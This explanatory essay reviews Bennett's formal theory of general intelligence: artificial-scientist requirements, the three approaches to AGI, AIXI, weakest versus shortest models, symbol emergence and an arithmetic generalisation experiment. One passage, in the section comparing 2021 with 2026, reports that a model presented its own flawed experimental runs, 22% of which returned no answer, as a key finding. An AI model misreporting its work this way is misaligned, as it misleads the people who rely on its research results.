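# Michael Timothy Bennett's early formal work on computable AGI and symbol emergence

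## Three approaches to general AI and the 2021 paper on an artificial scientist

Michael Timothy Bennett is a computer scientist who developed a formal theory of general intelligence as a doctoral student at the Australian National University in Canberra. A short author profile in The Conversation, *Michael Timothy Bennett*, also says that Bennett earlier co-founded the London company Eigen Technologies and worked as a developer on games such as The Sims. Bennett developed the theory in three texts. *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task*, which Bennett wrote alone, and *The Artificial Scientist* (2021), written with Yoshihiro Maruyama of the same university, are both from the 2021 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the field's name for a machine with the full range of human intellect. The third text, *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), is a preprint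 that Bennett posted on 21 May 2022 and revised six times, most recently on 22 November.

The central question in all three texts is what makes one explanation better than another at predicting cases a learner has not seen, when both fit everything it has seen. Suppose a learner knows only that 2 + 2 = 4 and 3 + 5 = 8. A list of those two sums and the rule of addition both fit the evidence, but only the rule gives an answer for 7 + 6. This example is easy because everyone already knows the rule. When nobody does, the learner needs some general basis for preferring one explanation to another.

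The traditional reason for preferring one explanation to another is simplicity. Bennett and Maruyama still followed this tradition in 2021, treating the compression of data as a strong guide to the truth. By the time of his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett had come to object that simplicity is a property of an explanation's form, while generalising to new cases depends on its function. The 2021 paper is the best place to see the background to his later theory.

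### What an artificial scientist would need

The paper starts from a test that the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel listed in a 2014 survey of the field, under which AGI has arrived once an AI independently produces research good enough to win a Nobel prize. The test does not specify what abilities a machine would need to pass it. Bennett and Maruyama try to list the necessary ones, but they do not claim that the list fully describes a good scientist.

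They define a scientist as someone who establishes truth by experiment rather than testimony, following the Royal Society's motto, "nullius in verba" ("take nobody's word for it"). Read literally, this definition would rule out most of what working scientists do, since they rely on other people's published results every day. The list requires only the weaker claim that a scientist must be able to check things without being told the answer.

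Such an agent must first be able to represent a hypothesis, which the paper defines as any statement that is either true or false. The choice of language does not matter at this stage. The agent also needs induction, because without testimony it can learn general truths only from what it observes. Deduction lets it derive what its knowledge already implies. Abduction lets it propose statements that might be true and would explain the evidence, and every testable hypothesis starts as such a statement.

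The agent must also reason about causes and explain what it finds. Experiments test whether one thing causes another, usually because people want to reproduce or prevent the effect. An explanation is useful only if its audience can follow it. Even simple symbolic models of familiar subjects take a lot of training to read, and models at the frontier of science would be far harder. Bennett and Maruyama therefore conclude that a model experts can inspect is not enough, and that an artificial scientist should be fluent in natural language.

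The agent must then choose which hypotheses to pursue, because computation is finite and it cannot test them all. Facts alone do not determine what one ought to do (the paper cites Hume on this point), so the designers must give the agent a standard for judging hypotheses. Bennett and Maruyama want that standard to cover both how plausible a hypothesis is and how much anyone would gain from settling it.

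When planning experiments, an agent must consider the resources they use and the risks they carry. An experiment that confirms nothing outright may still be worth running if it helps the agent choose later experiments that will settle several important hypotheses. Other experiments could leave the agent unable to continue. The paper suggests judging a series of experiments by the geometric mean of their outcomes instead of the arithmetic mean. Suppose an experiment has an equal chance of tripling the agent's resources or wiping them out. The arithmetic mean is 1.5 times the starting stock, an apparent gain, but the geometric mean is √(3 × 0) = 0. The geometric mean is the better guide for an agent that intends to keep experimenting, because repeating such a gamble will eventually wipe out its resources.

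Finally, the agent has to act in the world. The paper connects this with enactive cognition, the view that thinking is something an organism does with its body in its surroundings, rather than a separate process that sends them commands. On this view, cognition can also extend into the environment, as when a person stores information there and retrieves it later. Bennett and Maruyama do not fully endorse the view, and remark that even a laptop arguably has a body. Their practical argument is that an agent can learn faster if it can set up the situation it wants to learn from instead of waiting for that situation to occur by chance.

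### Fixed symbols and the grounding problem

To compare ways of building such a machine, Bennett and Maruyama treat intelligence as prediction. Given a situation, which is a partial description of the state in which it must act, an agent has to reach a correct decision, which the 2021 paper calls a "response". They classify approaches by how the agent gets from the situation to the decision. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Wlodek Duch's 2008 survey divided AI into symbolic, emergentist and hybrid approaches, and a "universal" category was added later. Bennett and Maruyama use three categories, which they call logicist, emergentist and universalist, and leave the hybrid approach for their conclusion.

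A logicist system describes the world with a finite set of symbols that people chose in advance. Logical connectives join the symbols into statements, which can carry probabilities or serve as rules about what the agent may do. The system can learn such rules from examples, which is called inductive logic programming. It learns a test of whether a decision is correct in a given situation. To act in a new situation, it works out which decision passes the test.

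The advantages are considerable. People can read a hypothesis in a language they designed and easily add constraints to it. Finding a hypothesis that satisfies all the constraints is hard in the worst case, but mature solvers do it fairly efficiently and can guarantee an optimal result. The approach also suits causal reasoning, since researchers usually define causal relations in symbols already.

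The main objection is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. A symbol in a computer is related to other symbols, but those relations alone do not connect it to anything outside the machine. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, gives the example of the word "cat", which is only a sound until someone interprets it. In a logicist system the human user does the interpreting, so the meaning is in the user's head. An artificial scientist would need some link between its symbols and what it senses and does.

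Solving that would still leave the question of which symbols to use. A vocabulary that people fixed beforehand may be poorly suited to phenomena they did not foresee, and even experts may not understand explanations written in it. Bennett and Maruyama regard this as the less obvious and perhaps more significant difficulty. They suggest that good symbols are part of the solution to a task, because they mark the distinctions that matter for success in it. They add that writing a hypothesis in logic does not make it accurate, so a logicist system still needs a principle for choosing among the hypotheses that fit.

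### Learning from raw data

Emergentist systems start instead from simple processes below the level of symbols, such as the interaction of neurons, on the premise that complex behaviour, and perhaps symbols too, can arise from them. One line of work tries to form symbols explicitly by using statistical methods to cluster what a robot sees, hears and touches. Researchers had built an agent that linked the sound of the word "cup" with the look and other features of cups in its own experience, but they had not managed this for words like "opera" and "belief". The paper also classes ordinary neural networks as emergentist, although most of them map situations directly to decisions without symbols, as an image classifier does.

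Bennett and Maruyama could argue for the emergentist approach by citing its success in industry and the text written by GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Emergentist methods suit robots because nobody has to translate sensor readings into symbols first. They also looked like the most promising way for a machine to acquire human language, including its inconsistencies.

Bennett and Maruyama objected that this approach amounts to mimicry. Floridi and Chiriatti had reported in 2020 that GPT-3 appeared to have learned arithmetic but gave wrong answers to less common sums. Bennett and Maruyama took this as a sign that the model copied arithmetic without grasping its rules. They thought the same fault might explain why neural networks need so much data, because an agent that only mimics has to memorise every correct decision, while one that has learned the rule can work out the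 decision in any situation. Mimicry would be especially damaging to a scientist's explanations, because a plausible imitation of an explanation is no more useful than having no explanation.

The distinction is sound, but the evidence for applying it to neural networks in general was thin, because it came from one model and one kind of task. One would also expect errors on rare sums from a system that had partly learned the rule and could learn the rest with more training.

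### AIXI and the shortest program

The universalist approach starts by defining the best conceivable agent and leaves how to build it for later. Universalists reason that for any one environment, some program makes the best possible decisions, so there should also be a program that does best across all environments. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, is an attempt to define that program. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a survey of the theory, says its great attraction is that a single formal definition of intelligence yields an essentially unique agent, and that existing AI methods can be seen as approximations to it.

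The definition depends on measuring simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x:

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here U is the machine that runs the programs and |p| is the length of program p in bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

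AIXI applies this preference for short programs to its own history. Every program that reproduces what the agent has experienced counts as a hypothesis about its environment and receives a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the program's length in bits, a scheme devised by Ray Solomonoff. Each extra bit halves the weight, so if a 100-bit program and a 110-bit program both fit the past, the shorter one counts 2^10 = 1,024 times as much. AIXI then averages the programs' forecasts by weight and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No other agent can do at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one, a guarantee that Bennett called subjective in 2022. A specialised agent may still outperform AIXI in the environments it is designed for, but it will do worse elsewhere.

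Nobody can build AIXI, because no algorithm computes Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suppose a program could compute it. A second program could use it to go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program might be a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. The practical obstacle is that some programs never stop. To be sure that no shorter program prints a given string, one would have to run all the shorter programs, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually finish. AIXI faces the same obstacle when it looks for every program that fits its past.

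Bennett and Maruyama do not treat AIXI's incomputability as a decisive objection, because researchers have built working approximations of it. They credit AIXI with the best available account of plausibility, which is to prefer the hypothesis that compresses experience most. They also claim that the most compressed representation must isolate causal relations, but their support for this is weaker than the claim. They cite a 2018 method by Budhathoki and Vreeken that uses compression to infer the direction of cause and effect. That a method can find the direction in some data does not show that compression always will, and some pairs of variables compress equally well whichever is taken as the cause.

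The 2021 paper's objection to AIXI would apply even to a good approximation of it. AIXI maximises reward, so any other quality of a scientist, including the ability to explain itself, has to come from the reward function. Writing a reward function that guarantees such complex behaviour may be no easier than building AGI some other way.

### The case for a hybrid, in 2021 and in 2026

Bennett and Maruyama conclude that none of the three suffices alone, "at least in the near term", but that together they cover the whole list. Universalist theory supplies a measure of plausibility. Logicist methods supply readable hypotheses, planning and causal reasoning. Emergentist methods connect the system to the world and may give it symbols as fluid as those of natural language. The argument relies most on the need for explanations, which appears in the case against each approach. Checking the approaches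 against a list also cannot show that their strengths survive when someone combines them. As starting points for a combination, Bennett and Maruyama name Richard Evans's Apperception Engine and Bennett's own theory of tasks, with its "Intensional Solution". Bennett kept the general conclusion in the 2025 survey, where he redraws the categories but still says that an artificial scientist requires a fusion of methods.

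The part of the case that rested on GPT-3's arithmetic no longer holds. The mathematician Litt (2026) recalls in *A beginning for mathematics* that AI systems could not reliably add two numbers as late as 2023. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) in *On mass-produced math*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. Open problems have no published answers to copy, so rote mimicry cannot explain these results. They are also evidence against Bennett's 2025 statement that large models like GPT-4 "struggle with novelty and always will". However, mathematics does not test several items on the 2021 list, because a proof needs no laboratory or body. Models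 do less well on broader research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Bennett and Maruyama required an artificial scientist to design experiments and judge their outcomes, and GPT-6 Astra made mistakes in both in an earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. It ran a pilot experiment on other models with too small a text allowance, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about those models.

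Many of the new proofs come with a certificate from Lean, a proof checker, which makes it hard to say whether they support the emergentist approach or the hybrid. A checker is a logicist system in the 2021 sense, with symbols and rules that people fixed in advance. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that every line of the arguments it checks comes down to steps so basic that a computer can verify them mechanically. Discovery seems to depend on the checker much less. In OpenAI's account of ten earlier results, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments first and formalised them afterwards. Of the 372 results in October, 42% had a complete Lean certificate according to Leech and colleagues, and about a third according to Quanta Magazine. Neural models can evidently find proofs without a checker,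 which supports the emergentists. The checker adds what Bennett and Maruyama said neural networks lacked, a reason to trust the answer that does not depend on how plausible it sounds. It also brings back a little of the grounding problem, since someone has to see that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the question. It is fair to call the combination a hybrid, though a lopsided one. The neural model does the discovering, which Bennett and Maruyama doubted it could do, and no separate component ranks hypotheses by the length of the shortest program, as the universalist part of their plan would have required.

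## The 2021 theory of tasks, solutions and symbols

Bennett developed his theory of tasks, one of the two starting points that he and Maruyama named for a hybrid, in three texts during 2021. In April, *Intensional Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) defined a task by the states of a machine's hardware. In July, *Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) applied the idea to ethics. In September, *Symbol Emergence and The Solutions to Any Task* (Bennett, 2021) revised both and expanded their account of language.

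All three texts contrast a list with a rule. In the text on ethics, the list contains every pair of situation and decision that counts as ethical, and the rule is a sentence true of exactly those pairs. The rule lets an agent explain its judgements. Bennett and Maruyama wanted an agent to learn from examples what most people in a population consider ethical. They left open how a population comes to have norms.

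In the two earlier texts they wrote such rules in perceptual symbols, a notion from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. A perceptual symbol is part of the state of an agent's sensors and actuators, which in a computer is a pattern of bits. They thought this dealt with the symbol grounding problem, since a bit in memory is a physical thing and represents only itself. By September Bennett had replaced perceptual symbols with a "physically implementable language", any language that hardware can express, for instance through the arrangement of its transistors. This made the choice of language an explicit part of the theory. He also now allowed a task to have several equally good rules.

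### A task as a set of hardware states

The formal definition starts with a finite set of binary variables, X1 to Xn. Bennett and Maruyama had argued in April that such variables are enough, because no physical memory can store a number with unlimited precision and no sensor or actuator could use one.

Z is the set of all complete or partial assignments of values to these variables. With two variables it has nine members, since each variable can be 0, 1 or unspecified. G is the set of goal states, the members of Z that satisfy some goal to an acceptable degree or with an acceptable probability. S is the set of situations, and every situation is part of at least one goal state, so a correct decision always exists. A decision then takes three steps:

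1. The agent is in a situation s from S.
2. It selects a state r from Z that contains s, and writes r to memory.
3. If r is in G, the agent has succeeded.

The state r is the decision. It includes the situation and adds what the agent does, which may be anything from a motor command to a complex plan. The definition covers only this one choice, not what happens next, so if an agent needs to take several actions in sequence, r must include all of them as a plan.

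A situation alone does not determine which decision is correct. The agent also needs a statement that, together with S, yields exactly the members of G. In 2021 Bennett called such a statement a "solution", and he later called it a "model" of the task. A task usually has many solutions, and they differ in how well they carry over to situations the agent has not seen.

### The rules of chess and the list of all games

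One could define chess by listing every legal game or by giving the rules, and both would pick out the same games. Each line of the list is also a sort of rule, one that declares a single game legal. Bennett distinguishes these statements from the rules of chess by how much each rules out. A statement is weaker than another if it is true of more hardware states. The rules of chess are weak statements that together are just strong enough to separate legal games from illegal ones. A line of the list is as strong as a statement can be, since it is true of only one game.

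The Intensional Solution of a task is the model made of the weakest rules that still determine the correct decisions. The Extensional Solution lists every correct decision. Bennett and Maruyama illustrate the difference with a computer processor's instruction to add two numbers. For eight-bit numbers, the list needs 65,536 entries for the input values alone, and more to cover every choice of where to read the inputs and store the result. The rule needs only the logic of binary addition and a way to interpret the labels of the storage locations.

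Bennett calls an agent that always constructs Intensional Solutions an "intentional agent", because people usually state an intention by describing what all successes have in common. He calls an agent that constructs Extensional Solutions a "mimic". Both learn from an ostensive definition, a set of examples that covers only some of the task's situations. The mimic cannot decide what to do in the other situations, but the intentional agent may have found the rule for the whole task.

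Mimicry is faster because a mimic looks up its decision, whereas an agent that knows only the rules may have to search for a long time. Bennett therefore suggests that the best agent might construct both kinds of solution. The April text gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its fixed part contained the rules of Go, which determine the legal moves, and its learned part was closer to a list, a quick guide to which of those moves were good.

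Bennett argues that an intentional agent would qualify as AGI, since no other learner could match it across all tasks. The 2021 argument for this is weaker than it looks. He calls an ostensive definition "sufficient" if its Intensional Solutions also solve the full task, and concludes that an intentional agent with a sufficient ostensive definition will be as accurate as possible. This conclusion follows from the definition of "sufficient" and gives no reason to expect weak rules to need fewer examples than strong ones.

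Bennett's actual reason is his reading of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation. He takes it to mean that an explanation should assert no more than it has to, because a statement that rules out less has fewer ways of being false. On this reading, any Intensional Solution will do, however long. But he still expects to find one among the shortest models, so weakness and simplicity are not yet competing criteria in the theory.

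### A two-bit task

A very small task shows what is still missing. Let X1 be the situation and X2 what the agent adds, and suppose that X2 = 1 is always correct. The agent has seen one example, in which X1 = 0 and X2 = 1. The hardware has four complete states, and at least three statements fit the example:

| Statement | States (X1, X2) in which it is true | Allowed when X1 = 0 | Allowed when X1 = 1 |
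|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 0 and X2 = 1 | (0,1) | X2 = 1 | nothing |
| X2 = 1 | (0,1), (1,1) | X2 = 1 | X2 = 1 |
| X1 = 1 or X2 = 1 | (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | X2 = 1 | X2 = 0 or X2 = 1 |

The first statement, the mimic's, memorises the example and leaves the agent without a decision when X1 = 1. The second is the desired rule. The third is the weakest, since it is true of three states, but it is useless in the new situation because it permits both values of X2. An agent that picked the weakest statement that fits would learn nothing about unseen cases.

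Bennett's remedy is to measure the weakness of a model's parts as well as the whole. The statement is split at its connectives and the pieces are measured, then split again, until only single conditions remain. He leaves the exact measure to later work. In the two-bit task, counting the states in which each of the smallest pieces is true would not separate the third statement from the desired rule. The third statement splits into X1 = 1 and X2 = 1, and each is true in two states, as is the desired rule. The difference is that X1 = 1 does not help explain the example. Bennett says that an Intensional Solution should contain no more weakening connectives, such as "or", than it needs. This would exclude the third statement, but he does not turn it into a formula.

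Bennett points out that if the language allows only finitely many models, a program can also find the weakest rules by searching through all the models and comparing them, so an Intensional Solution is computable. The number of statements with different meanings grows quickly, from 16 with two bits to about 4.3 billion with five. He concedes that this approach moves the difficulty of building AGI into the design of the language.

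Bennett and Maruyama also held that the weakest rule discards mere correlations and keeps causes, and in the text on ethics they concluded that bias resulting from correlations would disappear. Adding a third bit, X3, casts doubt on this. Suppose the situation now consists of X1 and X3, which are equal in every example, and the correct value of X2 is always the value of X1. The rules "X2 equals X1" and "X2 equals X3" both fit the examples, and they are equally weak because each is true of four of the eight states. Weakness therefore gives no reason to choose "X2 equals X1", although only that rule will keep working once X1 and X3 differ.

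### How signals get their meaning

The 2021 account of language builds on Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher who helped found the study of signs. Computer scientists usually treat a symbol as a pair, a sign and its referent, the thing it refers to. Peirce added an interpretant, the effect of the sign on whoever perceives it. When someone says "horse", the sign is the sound and the referent is the animal. In Bennett and Maruyama's version, the interpretant is the set of memories the sound brings back, such as how horses look and smell. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues explain in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems* (2018) that the interpretant allows one sign to mean different things in different communities and contexts.

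Bennett proposes that an agent's interpretant is the Intensional Solution of its task. Anything the agent senses is a signal if it is relevant to success in the task. To turn the signal into a decision, a program searches for decisions that satisfy the model. A signal's meaning is therefore its significance for a goal. For example, the sound of a dinner bell means food to an agent that gets hungry, but an agent that never gets hungry would ignore it.

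Bennett also concludes that a symbol and a symbol system are the same kind of thing, differing only in size. A task such as staying alive contains smaller tasks such as finding food, and the model of each task serves as the interpretant of a symbol. Where one symbol ends and the next begins therefore depends on how one divides the task, which Bennett thinks is also true of natural language. The idea accounts for vocabulary better than grammar. It does not explain, for example, why "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ in meaning although they contain the same words.

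For two agents to communicate, a signal must mean roughly the same to both. Bennett expects this to happen when they have similar compulsions, such as hunger and pain, because they then face similar tasks and construct similar models. They also have to learn in each other's company, because otherwise their models would not include other agents. To decode a signal, an agent watches another agent act and looks for a goal that would explain the action under its own model. For example, someone who sees a person take drugs away from an addicted relative assumes that the person cares about the relative, and infers that the aim is to prevent an overdose. If the agent finds no such goal, it has to imagine a modified model that the other might have. To encode a signal, an agent works out what the others are trying to do, predicts how they would react to each decision it could make, and chooses the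 one with the most favourable reaction, whether it means to cooperate or to deceive.

Bennett's main example is an artificial dog that lives among real dogs. Each day the owner rings a bell, the other dogs run to one spot, and food appears there. The artificial dog comes to associate the bell and the running with the end of hunger. After some bad experiences, it also associates pain with a larger dog's growl or a person approaching with a stick. It may then growl at a smaller dog to get that dog's food, combining what it learned about pain and hunger.

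The growl is the more convincing half of the example because the dog uses it as a signal to change what another animal does. The bell only predicts food, as dark clouds predict rain. The bell also raises the problem of the third bit again. Since the bell and the running always occur together, one dog may learn to respond to the bell and another to the running, and they will discover the difference only when the bell rings and nobody runs. Similar compulsions therefore do not guarantee similar models. They also do not determine which sound a community will use for food, since almost any sound would do. Bennett says repeated interaction will produce conventions where cooperation is beneficial, but he does not describe how.

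The two earlier texts went further and proposed a "Mirror Symbol Hypothesis", named after the mirror neurons that fire both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. In Bennett and Maruyama's theory, a symbol likewise applies to an agent's own experience and to the same experience in someone else. They thought this might let a machine empathise, provided its compulsions and experiences resembled human ones, but admitted that such compulsions would be very difficult to design.

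Bennett acknowledges that all of this is argument. He mentions an agent that had learned Intensional Solutions to binary arithmetic and other trivial tasks, but the 2021 paper reports no experiment on language.

### Taniguchi's naming games

The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi and his collaborators have studied the same question mostly by building systems. In a 2018 survey, they argued that researchers should replace the symbol grounding problem with a "symbol emergence problem", because people invent, share and change symbols rather than receive a finished set that only needs connecting to the world. Bennett and Maruyama agreed, but complained that clustering sensory data, the field's usual method, explained little beyond the clustering itself. In Bennett's theory, an agent groups things by their importance to a goal. A dog that wants to avoid pain has reason to treat a growl and a raised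 stick as the same kind of thing, even though they look and sound nothing alike.

Taniguchi's programme has since acquired the explicit mechanism for agreeing on words that Bennett's theory lacks. In the Metropolis–Hastings naming game, which *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026) describes, two agents attend to the same object and each forms its own internal representation of it. The speaker proposes a word that suits its representation. The listener accepts the word with probability

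r = min(1, P(z | speaker's word) / P(z | listener's word))

where z is the listener's own representation of the object. If z has a probability of 0.2 under the proposed word and 0.4 under the word the listener was using, the listener accepts half the time. It always accepts a word that fits at least as well as its own. Neither agent can see the other's representation, and nobody tells them whether they are right. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) extends this into a hypothesis about language in general, called collective predictive coding. On this view a symbol system emerges as many agents jointly infer a hidden variable that they share.

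In the newest version, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa (2026), in *From joint attention to shared symbols*, ask why attending to the same object should help at all. Their answer is that a common cause makes the agents' internal states z1 and z2 statistically dependent, and they measure the dependence by

V = log [ p(z1, z2) / (p(z1) p(z2)) ]

Suppose there are four equally common kinds of object and both agents always recognise them. Each pair of matching states then occurs with probability 1/4, compared with 1/16 if the states were independent, so V is log 4. When the world divides into categories like this, a category can serve as the meaning of a shared word. In a simulation with 256 objects of four kinds, two agents saw each object through their own noisy sensors and played the naming game. Over 16 runs, they recovered the four kinds better on average than agents in the control conditions.

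This is a small-scale demonstration, but Bennett's account had less support. Taniguchi and colleagues take joint attention for granted and say that their model does not explain how shared goals or the intention to communicate arise. Bennett starts from goals but has no procedure by which two agents settle on a word. His distinctive claim, that meaning exists only in relation to a goal, needs a different test of whether agents with the same sensory data but different goals form different symbols.

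### The Apperception Engine and the limits of observation

*The Artificial Scientist* compares Bennett's theory with the Apperception Engine from *Making sense of sensory input* (2019). Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues designed this program to explain sequences of sensor readings. Its explanations are short theories in a logical language, with objects, starting conditions, rules and constraints. In one of their examples, two sensors switch on and off over ten time steps, and some readings are missing. A theory that explains the sequence gives each sensor a hidden state that cycles through three values, so that the sensor is on for two steps and off for one. The two sensors start at different points in the cycle. The theory fills in the missing readings, including those for the first and last steps, when neither sensor had a reading.

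The engine accepts only theories that form a unified whole, a requirement inspired by Kant. Chains of relations must connect all the objects, every property must belong to a constraint (such as "each sensor is either on or off"), each moment must satisfy all the constraints, and causal rules must link each moment to the next. The rules may not mention particular objects, so none can apply to one sensor alone. The engine searches for the smallest theory that meets these requirements.

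The engine did well on small problems. It predicted the next letter in 23 of 30 sequence puzzles and was right 97.3% of the time on cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Evans and colleagues also removed parts of the design to see which ones mattered. Without the requirement that every property belong to a constraint, accuracy fell below 7% on every kind of task they tried. Without the preference for small theories, it fell from 73.3% to 56.6% on rhythms and tunes, but by less than four points on the letter puzzles and automata. Even without this preference, the engine tries simpler vocabularies first, so the small drops may understate how much simplicity matters. Evans and colleagues add that shorter theories transfer better because their rules have fewer conditions. Such rules apply to more cases, so it is hard to separate the benefit of brevity from the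 benefit of generality in this system.

Bennett and Maruyama regard the engine and the theory of tasks as complementary. They credit it with being a working program that anyone can use. The engine's main limitation for their purposes is that it explains what an agent senses but does not select the agent's actions. Evans and colleagues thought actions would not be hard to add, but left them for later.

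They also argue that requiring universal rules would make the engine fail on some tasks. Suppose an agent has to complete random binary strings after seeing part of each. The strings have nothing in common, so the engine would search for a general rule and find none. The Intensional Solution would simply list the strings, which makes it the same as the Extensional Solution in this case. The contrast fairly describes what the two approaches favour, but "fail" is too strong, because the engine's language can express a theory that memorises a single string. Hidden states can act as a counter that steps through the string one bit at a time, though the theory would be about as long as the string. Evans and colleagues also extended the engine to cope with faulty readings. Neither approach could predict a random string it had not seen.

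Their last example is a problem for both the engine and the Intensional Solution. The task is to combine two binary numbers, and both the sum and the product always count as correct. For each pair of numbers, the agent sees only one correct answer, chosen by a fair coin toss. It might see 6 for the numbers 2 and 3, and 5 for the numbers 1 and 4. Bennett and Maruyama expect the engine to fail because no single rule covers the answers. The Intensional Solution would be that one must multiply 2 and 3, add 1 and 4, and so on through the examples, which is far more specific than the truth.

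The reason is the definition of a model, which has to yield exactly the correct decisions in the examples and no others. The true rule, "give the sum or the product", also permits 5 for the numbers 2 and 3. The agent has never seen that answer, so the definition treats it as wrong and excludes the true rule. No preference among models can help, because the true rule is not one of them. Observing the same pairs again would not help either if the coin's result for each pair stays fixed. The agent has to experiment by answering 5 where it has only seen 6 and finding out whether 5 is also correct.

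## The arithmetic experiment and the later versions of the theory

In the 2022 preprint, Bennett restates the theory of tasks in terms of a vocabulary, the finite set of true-or-false tests that an agent's hardware can carry out. A statement is a set of tests that can be true together, and the language contains all such statements. A model is a set of tests that, given the situations of a task, yields exactly its correct decisions. The agent learns from a child task, which has some of the situations and correct decisions of a larger parent task, and it generalises if its model also fits the parent.

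Bennett offers a proof that the weakest model has the best chance of generalising in this way. Proposition 4 addresses the possible objection that the weakest model is usually also the shortest. In it, Bennett describes a task where the two differ and concludes that choosing the shortest model is neither necessary nor sufficient for the best chance of generalising from a child task to its parent.

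### A short model and a weak one

Bennett measures a model's length by the number of tests in it, and its weakness by the number of statements in the language that contain all those tests. His example has six statements and eleven tests, which are named by letters. The agent meets two situations, {a, b} and {e, b}.

| Statement | Situation it contains | Correct decision? | Allowed by {z} | Allowed by {j, k} |
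|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c, d, j, k, z} | {a, b} | yes | yes | yes |
| {e, b, g, d, j, k, z} | {e, b} | yes | yes | yes |
| {e, b, c, d, k} | {e, b} | no | no | no |
| {a, f, c, d, j} | neither | – | no | no |
| {a, f, c, h, j, k} | neither | – | no | yes |
| {e, f, g, h, j, k} | neither | – | no | yes |

Both {z} and {j, k} pick out exactly the correct decisions. A preference for brevity selects {z} because it is shorter, while a preference for weakness selects {j, k} because it allows four statements rather than two.

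The lengths depend on which tests have their own names. If the hardware had a single test for "j and k", the weaker model would also have a length of one. In another example in the preprint, where the task is to copy two bits, the test i means "j and k", so {i}, {j, k} and {i, j, k} all express the same rule with lengths of one, two and three.

The counts of two and four also incorrectly assume that the six statements are the whole language. Bennett's definition admits every combination of tests that can be true together, so it includes the six statements and every subset of each one. With these subsets included, 112 statements contain {z} and only 77 contain {j, k}, which reverses the order. {z} and {j, k} are then no longer models of the same task, because {a, b, j, k} satisfies one but not the other.

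No other example would help under that definition, as long as every situation has a correct decision. For any two models of a task, adding the first model's tests to a situation gives a correct decision, which must also contain the second model's tests. Any test that belongs to only one of the models must therefore already be in every situation, so dropping it changes no decision. This means the tests that all the models share form a model themselves, which is both the shortest and the weakest.

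Proposition 4 needs a different way of counting, in which weakness is the number of complete statements a model allows, one for each state of the hardware. Bennett tacitly counts this way in both his example and his experiment.

### The arithmetic trials

The experiment used strings of eight bits, four for the input of an addition or multiplication and four for the output. If the input is a pair of two-bit numbers, 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 10110101. There are 16 possible inputs, so 16 of the 256 possible strings are correct.

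In each trial a program chose one of the eight positions and deleted that bit from all 16 correct strings. The remaining seven bits were the situation, and the agent had to restore the missing one. The program drew 6, 10 or 14 of the 16 examples as a child task and constructed two models that fitted them, the weakest and the shortest. It then used each model to complete all 16 strings. Bennett counted a trial as a success only if all 16 were correct. He ran between 75 and 256 trials for each setting.

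| Operation | Examples shown | Success, weakest model | Success, shortest model | Correct strings recovered, weakest | Correct strings recovered, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% ± 3.9 | 10% ± 3.7 | 75% | 48% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% ± 6.4 | 13% ± 4.8 | 91% | 69% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% ± 10.6 | 24% ± 9.7 | 98% | 91% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% ± 2.6 | 1% ± 1.1 | 74% | 58% |
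| Multiplication | 10 | 16% ± 4.5 | 8% ± 3.4 | 86% | 78% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% ± 6.1 | 21% ± 5.0 | 96% | 93% |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. The standard errors of the recovery scores are at most 1.2 points.

The weakest model did better in every setting, though only by a few trials for addition with six examples. The August 2022 version adds that the shortest model never succeeded in a trial where the weakest failed. Bennett summarizes the results by saying that the weakest model succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often, which gives too much prominence to the least certain comparison. The factor of five comes from success rates of 5% and 1%, or roughly a dozen successes against two or three. The results with 14 examples are better evidence.

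The shortest model did surprisingly poorly at addition. With 14 examples, two strings remain unseen and each lacks one bit, so guessing both bits at random would succeed 25% of the time, while the shortest model succeeded 24% of the time. Its results with fewer examples may largely reflect one easy case. The sum of two two-bit numbers is at most 6, so the first output bit is always 0, and about one trial in eight would have required predicting only that bit. Preferring short models may have worked badly because the rule for addition is not short in this language. The rule needs "exclusive or" (one or the other but not both), which takes several symbols to write with "and", "or" and "not". A language with a symbol for "exclusive or" might have given a different result.

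The recovery scores are weaker evidence than the success rates, because they count the correct strings a model allows without subtracting the wrong ones. A model that allowed all 256 strings would score 100%, so the measure favours weak models. An agent that only memorised its examples would score 38%, 63% or 88%, depending on how many it had seen.

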